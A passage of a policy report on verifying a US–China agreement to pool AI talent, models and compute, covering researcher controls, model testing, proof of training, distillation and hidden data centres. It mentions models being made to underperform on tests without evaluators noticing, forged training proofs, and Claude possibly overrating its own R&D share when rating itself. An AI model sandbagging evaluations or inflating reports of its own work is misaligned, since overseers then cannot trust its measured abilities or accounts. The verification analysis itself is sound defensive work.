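Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the Verifier, and that every visit last equally long so that nobody can identify those who had more to say. This would prevent eavesdropping, but it would not protect a researcher whose parents live under the government she is talking about. Baker and colleagues accept that enough secrecy and loyalty might let every accomplice lie successfully. They mention better lie detection as a theoretical remedy but do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

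Scher and Thiergart's optimism seems justified on narrow questions, such as whether an interviewee wrote the training code. She can show that she did by explaining it in technical detail, and a frightened impostor would still lack the knowledge to do the same. Harack and colleagues' doubts apply more strongly when inspectors ask what her former colleagues are doing now. The Verifier should therefore treat interviews as strong evidence about the interviewee's own work but weak evidence about anything her government might want to hide.

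### What is known about China's controls

Officials have confirmed only part of what the press has reported about controls on Chinese AI researchers. China's cabinet, the State Council, published exit rules in July 2026 that took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology imports and exports or are deemed to endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would learn how widely China applies the rules only from actual cases.

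The reports about particular labs rest on unnamed sources. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now needed official approval for any trip abroad. According to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not comment.

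In September, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says it was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone under the earlier curbs. The ministry again did not respond.

Only some of the events in the Manus case are confirmed. Manus, which makes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company, and China's commerce ministry said in January that it would review the sale. Beijing later blocked it, and in August Manus said it would resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*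 (2026).

What happened to the founders is less certain. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that officials summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March, questioned them about investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. They faced no criminal charges. In August the Financial Times' sources said that China planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to now財經's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*.

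These accounts describe Beijing keeping people in the country. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, joked that Chinese researchers who had come home might have made "one way journeys". If the accounts are right, China could promise with some confidence that its named researchers will not leave for an American company. None of the accounts describes Beijing ordering a private lab's researchers to work somewhere else, though the party-state has other means of pressing a firm to reassign its staff.

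The same controls make it harder for the partner to know whether a researcher is speaking freely. They could also stop her from travelling to a project outside China. A neutral location such as Singapore would only partly solve this, because the Manus founders were based there when Beijing called them back, according to the Financial Times. A researcher whose family needs permission to leave China has good reason to be careful what she says, even in private abroad.

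The agreement should therefore give named researchers and their immediate families exit permits for the length of the pledge, and let the families live near the project. If Beijing cancels a permit, the project should record the affected researcher as withdrawn. This would make the most obvious form of pressure visible, but it would not remove every form, since a researcher also has parents, friends and a future career in China.

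Beijing's list of people who need travel approval would be useful to a Verifier. If officials do choose names by importance, the list shows whom the state considered valuable before it had any reason to impress a partner. A declared senior researcher who had never needed approval would deserve a longer interview. Beijing would be reluctant to hand over the whole list, but it could let inspectors check a few names against it.

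### Voluntary staff in the United States

The US government has no comparable hold over private researchers. The Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not normally order people to keep working for an employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also voids most non-compete agreements. Congress drafted doctors into the armed forces in the 1950s, so it might be able to conscript engineers in a war, but conscription would be a strange way to staff a joint project with China. Harack and colleagues note that wartime programmes such as the Manhattan Project restricted scientists' travel and contacts, but that extreme limits on personal liberty are politically difficult in liberal countries.

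Whole teams can leave a lab at short notice. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Individual researchers also leave on principle. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the resignation in September 2026 of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Some American researchers would surely object to working with the Chinese state, and others might join a joint project because they see it as a way to end the race.

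The partner should therefore ask for a contract that each named researcher has signed with the project. A letter from the lab promising her services would be much weaker, because it would bind only the lab. The contract should state how long she expects to stay, how much notice she must give and how much of her pay depends on staying. Inspectors can check that the retention money is already in a separate account and that the payments are large enough to give her a reason to stay. They can also interview her, and she has less reason than a Chinese colleague to fear her government's reaction.

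The table shows how many of 60 researchers would remain if the same share resigned each year and nobody replaced them. The resignation rates are assumptions.

| Share resigning each year | Left after one year | Left after two years | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| 15% | 51 | 43 | 37 |
| 30% | 42 | 29 | 21 |

Retention pay would be expensive but affordable for governments. Walsh spoke of American companies offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Paying 60 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $600 million a year, while 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3 billion at the price Baker and colleagues use. Higher pay would do less to keep people who leave on principle, as Coxon did.

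A resignation can also be a disguised recall. An American lab that regretted its pledge could encourage a researcher to quit the project and then rehire her through a subsidiary. The project could not forbid her to take the job, but it could ask her in an exit interview where she is going. Whatever her reason for leaving, the United States should have to fill her role with someone who passes the same interview and test. If many American staff leave, China will quickly see it in the project's records. The United States would learn less from low turnover among Chinese staff, who might be staying because they have no choice.

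### Headcount when AI does part of the research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with staff on more than 90 per cent of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

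Anthropic's own models made these ratings. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). If Claude overrates its own part, the true share is lower than reported.

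An earlier attempt by Anthropic to judge its models' research ability also had problems. The company's risk report of February 2026 included a survey of 16 staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A Verifier should therefore check a lab's figure for automation before accepting it. She could have engineers from both partners rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two.

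Even a rough estimate of how much AI raises productivity helps in checking a pledge of staff, because it changes what a given number of people can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By that measure, 50 engineers now ship as much as 400 did. Progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to code, but a state that keeps a few dozen good engineers at home may be keeping more research capacity than the headcount suggests. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which Anthropic expects companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or more.

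Researchers also bring less to the project if they leave their AI agents behind. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An engineer who has spent a year directing such agents would get much less done with a laptop and an ordinary subscription. The declaration should state which models and how many chip-hours each pledged team uses for its agents, and the project should supply the same. Inspectors should run the joint exercise both with and without these tools, since only the run without them tests the researchers' own skill.

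Headcount still measures how many people can set the direction of research and review its results. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so an experienced reviewer may now contribute more to the project than several junior programmers. The party-state's 1,200 staff in the specimen declaration would therefore count for less than they would have a few years earlier, and the democracy's 60 named researchers would count for more.

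A lab with more staff also has more people who could notice a false declaration. Baker and colleagues argue for personnel checks because hundreds of people are hard to keep quiet, but they warn that the checks will weaken as AI replaces some of those people. They think managers, data-centre workers and people who oversee deployed AI may remain. Inspectors should therefore interview the technicians who run the machines as well as researchers, because the technicians would know how many chips the AI agents use and when that number changes.

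## Checking pledged models and know-how

Partners can test a pledged model, but tests show that a model has an ability much more reliably than they show that it lacks one. A model that solves a hard problem it has never seen must have the ability to solve it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Harack and colleagues therefore treat every test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, and note that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release.

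Tests are therefore better at exposing a state that overstates its lab's abilities than one that understates them. In the specimen declaration, both states said their best model scored 80 on a shared test. The partner can catch an exaggeration if a model scores 65 on fresh questions, but may never find out if the model could really score 95.

Honest testers can also underrate a model. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on maths tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A state could also make a model underperform on purpose. Harack and colleagues think it is unclear whether even experts with full access would notice this without extensive further experiments. A joint project would be more likely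 to notice than a visiting inspector, because engineers from both sides would use and retrain the model for months.

The test also has to be long enough. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the margin of error is about

2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a score of 80 per cent, the margin of error is 8 percentage points with 100 questions, 4 with 400 and 2 with 1,600. A test of 100 questions would very probably reveal the shortfall if a model's true score were 65 per cent, but could easily miss it if the true score were 75.

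### Checking a model step by step

The state first gives its partner a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model's weights file, before it knows what the tests will be. The partner recalculates the hash at every later step to check that it still has the same model.

The declaration should list a hash for each version of a model, because labs often store the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. CAISI tested such a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to be serving it to its own users. If the lab already sells the model, the partner can also ask the pledged model and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. This would help catch a state that hands over a weaker model than the one the lab's customers use.

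Next, the partner tests the model on secret questions at a site both sides trust. The site matters most before the partners exchange weights, because afterwards each can run tests on its own machines. Harack and colleagues recommend building the testing system in the open, so anyone can look for flaws, while keeping the questions private so no lab can train on them. For now, the partners would probably need a guarded room with no outside connection, because the protected environments on existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

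A partner could also use secret questions to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in its owner's armed forces. Experts from a neutral country could read the questions first. The lab's engineers should choose the settings for one round, since they know how to get a good score. The partner's engineers should then try to beat that score. If they easily succeed, the declared score was too low, whether or not the lab knew it.

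The partner then asks whether the declared training record could have produced this model. For pre-training, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model read 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) during pre-training and used 37 billion parameters per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It also reported using about 2.66 million chip-hours. These figures are consistent, because they imply that each chip averaged some 340 trillion operations a second, about a third of its rated speed at the precision commonly used for training. If DeepSeek had declared only 400,000 chip-hours, its chips would have had to run faster than they can at any precision suited to the job. A record with far more chip-hours than the model needed would also be suspicious, because the extra hours could have been used to train something else.

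This estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 to 7 per cent. If that is roughly right, the simplest check on a training record now covers only a small part of what a lab does with its chips.

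### Proof of training

The partner can get stronger evidence by repeating part of the training. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes how states might do this. Shavit designed the method to detect forbidden training runs, but the partner could also use it to check a pledge. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of its weights. The lab keeps enough of its data, code and settings to show how the model got from one snapshot to the next.

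For a pledged model, the lab would first commit to hashes of all these files. The Verifier would then choose a segment of the training run, load the snapshot from the start of that segment, and rerun the segment at the trusted site. If the record is true, the rerun should reproduce the lab's next snapshot.

Rerunning a sample of segments takes much less computing than training the model again. If DeepSeek had divided V3's pre-training into 1,000 equal segments, each would have taken about 2,700 chip-hours, and a cluster of 256 chips could rerun ten of them in four to five days. But if only one segment were false, ten chosen at random would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. The Verifier should therefore also rerun the segments in which the weights changed most, as Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021.

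Other researchers soon produced false proofs that passed the checks in Jia's scheme. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published new checks that caught every forgery known at the time. One relies on a model's tendency to perform unusually well on data it has just trained on. The Verifier can test whether a snapshot shows this effect for the data the lab says it had just used.

Rounding also makes it hard for inspectors to repeat training, as it does with inference, because two types of chip can produce slightly different weights from the same training step. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 8,500 times larger.

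No one has shown that proof of training would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues still list code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart call the shared trusted computers needed for the proof "a tall order". If a lab didn't save snapshots during training, it can't recreate them without repeating the run, so many existing models may never have a full proof. Post-training is also harder to replay, since a model may learn by using websites or other software that have since changed. Even a perfect proof of how the lab made one model wouldn't show whether it had made a better one.

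The method would be most useful for models trained after the pledge takes effect, because the project could then save the snapshots itself and choose segments to rerun while training was under way.

### Whether the know-how arrived

A state could deliver an authentic model without the knowledge needed to build the next one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, both use the same base model, and the company attributed all the improvement to post-training. Z.ai reported a 50 per cent gain on its own coding test. A partner that received the weights of GLM-5.2 in June would have had the same starting point as Z.ai, but not the training tasks and methods that produced the gain.

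Harack and colleagues suggest checking data and code separately. The partner can train a small model on the lab's data with a well-known public algorithm to see whether the data is as described. The partner can also run the lab's algorithm on public data to see whether it performs as declared. This would stop a lab from blaming its data for a fault in its code.

The project's engineers should then try to build a small model from the lab's files while the lab's staff stay out of the room. At a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute, this would take about 2,700 chip-hours. If their model does clearly worse than the lab's own model of the same size, something is missing, perhaps a data filter or a setting that nobody wrote down. The lab's staff can then explain what went wrong, and the engineers can try again.

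Testing models of several small sizes would also produce a curve showing how ability grows with compute. Harack and colleagues suggest using this curve to spot underperformance. If the full-size model scores well below the curve, the partner has grounds to suspect a hidden ability, which it would not have from a poor score alone. A score far above the curve would suggest that the lab had left something out of its files. Small experiments don't always predict large ones, however, so the partner should ask the lab to explain either result before accusing it.

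### When one government tests another's models

CAISI has already tested several Chinese models without any treaty, because their developers published the weights. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

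chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) converts the estimated abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months according to DeepSeek's own figures.

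The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one set of public maths problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a reasoning test with mostly secret questions, they scored 46 and 79. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the public tests, but such maths tests are also too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's estimate is the more convincing of the two because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

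In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately estimated that the leading models with published weights trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks, only eight of them at expert level, with five attempts at each task. The second used simulated attacks on computer networks. The main example had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model tried it ten times.

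| Model | Tests | American model of similar ability | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated attack | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
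| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model on cyber tasks, so a rival's testers can produce results that others would confirm. But a single model's measured gap behind the frontier varies by several months depending on the test. A pledge to contribute a model "no more than six months behind the frontier" would be worthless unless the partners had agreed on how to measure that gap.

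Both institutes belong to governments with a stake in the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation, also raised concerns about censorship and dangers to US national security. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underrated the open models slightly because it did not optimise its set-up for them. In a joint project, each side should test both sides' models, and a neutral institute should repeat a sample of the tests.

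### Disputed origins

The United States might also object that a Chinese model is partly American. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can give a weaker lab some of a stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this, as Yusuf Mahmood recounted in written testimony to a House committee. He said the companies opened fraudulent accounts to query American models on a large scale, in breach of the terms of service.

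Three US security agencies repeated the charge in September. MeriTalk reports that they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In November, the House's China committee and investigators from the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities taken from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also said that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

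Several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale and to the use of restricted American systems.

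The number of tokens doesn't show how much the Chinese labs gained. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but a much smaller amount of good data can make a large difference in post-training, so the charge could be true and important even at that scale.

Later results may not settle the question either. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A lag like that would fit the American account, but Washington was cutting Chinese labs off from rented chips at about the same time, which would also slow them down.

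A Verifier would struggle to detect distillation by examining a finished model. Harack and colleagues point out that distillation can use ordinary algorithms and amounts of compute, and that tracing every output of every large model would probably be infeasible. A joint project could have another way to check, because the Chinese labs would be handing over their training data and American companies may have kept the answers they sent to suspicious accounts. The partners could search for matches between the two at the trusted site without showing either collection to the other side. A lab could have reworded or deleted the answers, so finding no matches would not rule out distillation.

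The partners would do better to settle old claims before signing. They could agree not to reduce the credit for a contribution because of how a lab obtained its data before the baseline date, and require labs to declare any outside model they use after that date. In practice, the United States needs to know whether the Chinese lab can keep improving its models without access to American ones, and the rebuilding exercise would help to show this.

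### How quickly a pledged model ages

From February 2024 to June 2026, the median lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities lasted about seven weeks. If the partners took three months to negotiate access, test a model and argue over the results, the model would probably no longer be the best by the time they finished.

A model can fall several places in the rankings in that time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models.

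Measures of the gap between countries also go out of date quickly and can appear to conflict. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware later reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 per cent. New releases explain some of the difference, but the two reports may not use the same scale, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. A state that promises a certain score should therefore name the version of the test in its pledge.

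Checks on models have to be faster than checks on a lab's buildings or payroll. The state could register a fingerprint for every model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, within a day or two of finishing it. The partners could run the secret tests over the next two weeks and the slower reruns later. Z.ai also spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

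### Published and closed weights

Outsiders can examine many leading Chinese models more thoroughly than the best American ones. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. It accessed the American models through their developers' online services, and for the capability tests it used non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute would need an American lab's agreement to get equivalent access to that lab's best model.

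The way a model is hosted can limit how thoroughly outsiders can test it, as happened when American and British testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting restricted them to selected tests. They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the result was less certain than for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

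Publishing weights does not reveal how a lab made them. Alex Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but the list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases. A Verifier would still need the training records and the people who trained the model, as she would with an American lab.

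Published weights also add nothing to a pool, since the partner could already have downloaded them. UK AISI notes that once a developer has released weights, it can't withdraw them or control who uses them. China's real contribution would be its unpublished models, its training methods and its future work. A Verifier could still use the published models by testing a series of them and checking whether the next model fits the trend.

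China may also publish less in future. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such restrictions, American testers would lose the access that made CAISI's work possible, and each side would need the other's consent to test its models. The partners could prepare for this by keeping their own copies of every model published so far.

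American labs would have to disclose more at the start. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, although CAISI was able to test it. An inventory of models customers can use would have missed it. The American declaration should therefore also list unreleased models, with a fingerprint and a training record for each.

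## Looking for what was held back

A Verifier who has tested every model on a state's list still doesn't know whether the list is complete. Finding one hidden lab would show that it isn't, but if she searches 50 buildings and finds nothing, a lab could still be in the fifty-first. The random checks that reveal empty racks don't help, because they need a full list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all the places where a state might hide a lab.

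An inspector can still make hiding harder and estimate how likely a search was to find what was hidden. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in three countries in the early 1990s.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly checked that the material a state had declared was still there.

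Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. Elsewhere on the site, and at plants the inspectors had never heard of, Iraqi engineers were working to enrich uranium for a bomb. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear facilities, but its declarations of April 1991 left out the enrichment programme. A defector described the programme to American officials, and on 28 June inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the programme nine days later. It released many more documents in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and the IAEA did not have a coherent account of the programme until 1997.

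North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. It listed a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel and declared that the plant had extracted a small quantity in 1990, as the IAEA later told the Security Council. Extraction leaves liquid waste, whose composition should match that of the plutonium. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that the two did not match, and that this mismatch suggested North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

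The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two buildings missing from North Korea's declaration. Both looked like nuclear waste stores, and the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account. Waste samples from the buildings could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium existed, but North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. The IAEA formally demanded access on 9 February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors had needed about nine months to show that the declaration was unreliable, and a decade later the IAEA still could not verify that it was complete.

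South Africa was a much more helpful host. It signed its agreement in September 1991 and let inspectors into every place they asked to see. It had to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared the production registers of its enrichment plants with other evidence, such as the electricity one plant had used since 1980. Acting on a tip, they also visited an air-force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts described as a store and workshop.

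The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that the figures for uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, did not add up at either enrichment plant. Managers had put little value on the leftover uranium and had not measured it carefully, which the agency thought might explain the discrepancies. It found no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap and no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete.

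Six months later, President F.W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors had been inside the building at Vastrap without learning that it covered a shaft dug for a nuclear test. South Africa had no duty to report past weapons work, so its inventory could be accurate and still leave out the bombs.

After de Klerk's disclosure, inspectors went through the uranium records again. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that by September 1993 they could reconcile the highly enriched uranium that the pilot plant might have produced with the amount declared. Even with a cooperative government, this took two years in all, and checks on the less enriched uranium continued. The first year for which the IAEA concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material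 was in peaceful use was 2010. Some of that delay was procedural, since the agency draws this conclusion only for states that have accepted its Additional Protocol, which South Africa did in 2002.

In response to these three cases, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, traces that history.

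Hidden AI work would be harder to detect than hidden nuclear work in one respect, because a training run leaves no physical traces like those of uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can sample years later. The nearest substitutes are records of the chips a lab bought and the electricity it used. South Africa's old records survived by luck, so a pooling agreement should require labs to keep these records from the day talks begin.

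### Undeclared compute

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified facilities holding just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

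Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because the known cases account for only about 300,000, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, allowing for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. A separate estimate based on dealers inside China gave a similar total.

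Smuggled chips would be a problem even if Beijing wanted to declare everything. Sales records place them in other countries, and Beijing may not know which firms have them. A firm that declared its smuggled chips could expose its suppliers to American prosecutors. The partners could offer an amnesty for chips declared before a set date, which would remove one reason to hide them.

The Chinese state may also have bought some of these chips. In early October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company. They accuse him of selling more than $300 million of servers to the Chinese government with paperwork that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). No court has tested the charges. If they are true, the Chinese government knows where those servers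 are, but a partner checking the sales records would look for them in Malaysia and Singapore.

A Verifier can look for records that should agree but don't. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. She can also compare purchases with the space available for them. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that a Bangkok company was buying more servers than it had room to run, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plans are not a warning sign. In the same case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers from real Nvidia products to dummy servers, so inspectors can't rely on printed serial numbers.

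If records don't reveal what a state held back, the Verifier has to look for the building. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten for the signs that each size of site gives off. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed average of 400 trillion operations a second for every chip and don't account for the difficulty of making very large clusters work together.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to repeat DeepSeek V3's pre-training |
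|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 2.6 years |

Satellites are much less useful for finding sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten, who propose the 10,000-chip threshold, acknowledge that it rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A state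 could put the chips underground and generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors with enough electrical output for about 100,000 H100s.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could quickly repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work, but it would need about 19 months to match what all of Colossus could do in one month. Several sites linked together would be faster. A Verifier should therefore worry most about a hidden effort that builds on the joint project's own models, because this needs far less compute than starting from scratch.

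American compute can also go undetected. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that some American data centres appear in no news story, rumour or database, and that their estimates of a site's capacity based on its cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two. American intelligence agencies buy classified computing services from commercial cloud companies, so chips listed in an ordinary company's accounts may be used for secret work.

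If the partners track new chips, a hidden stock would stop growing and gradually go out of date, which would help the Verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips' work per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years new chips would be four times as efficient as the hidden ones. But as algorithms improve, the hidden chips can train stronger models.

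### A parallel team

A hidden team may be harder to find than a hidden data centre because it needs no special building and could use chips that the state has declared for another purpose. With AI agents to help, the team could fit on one floor of a university.

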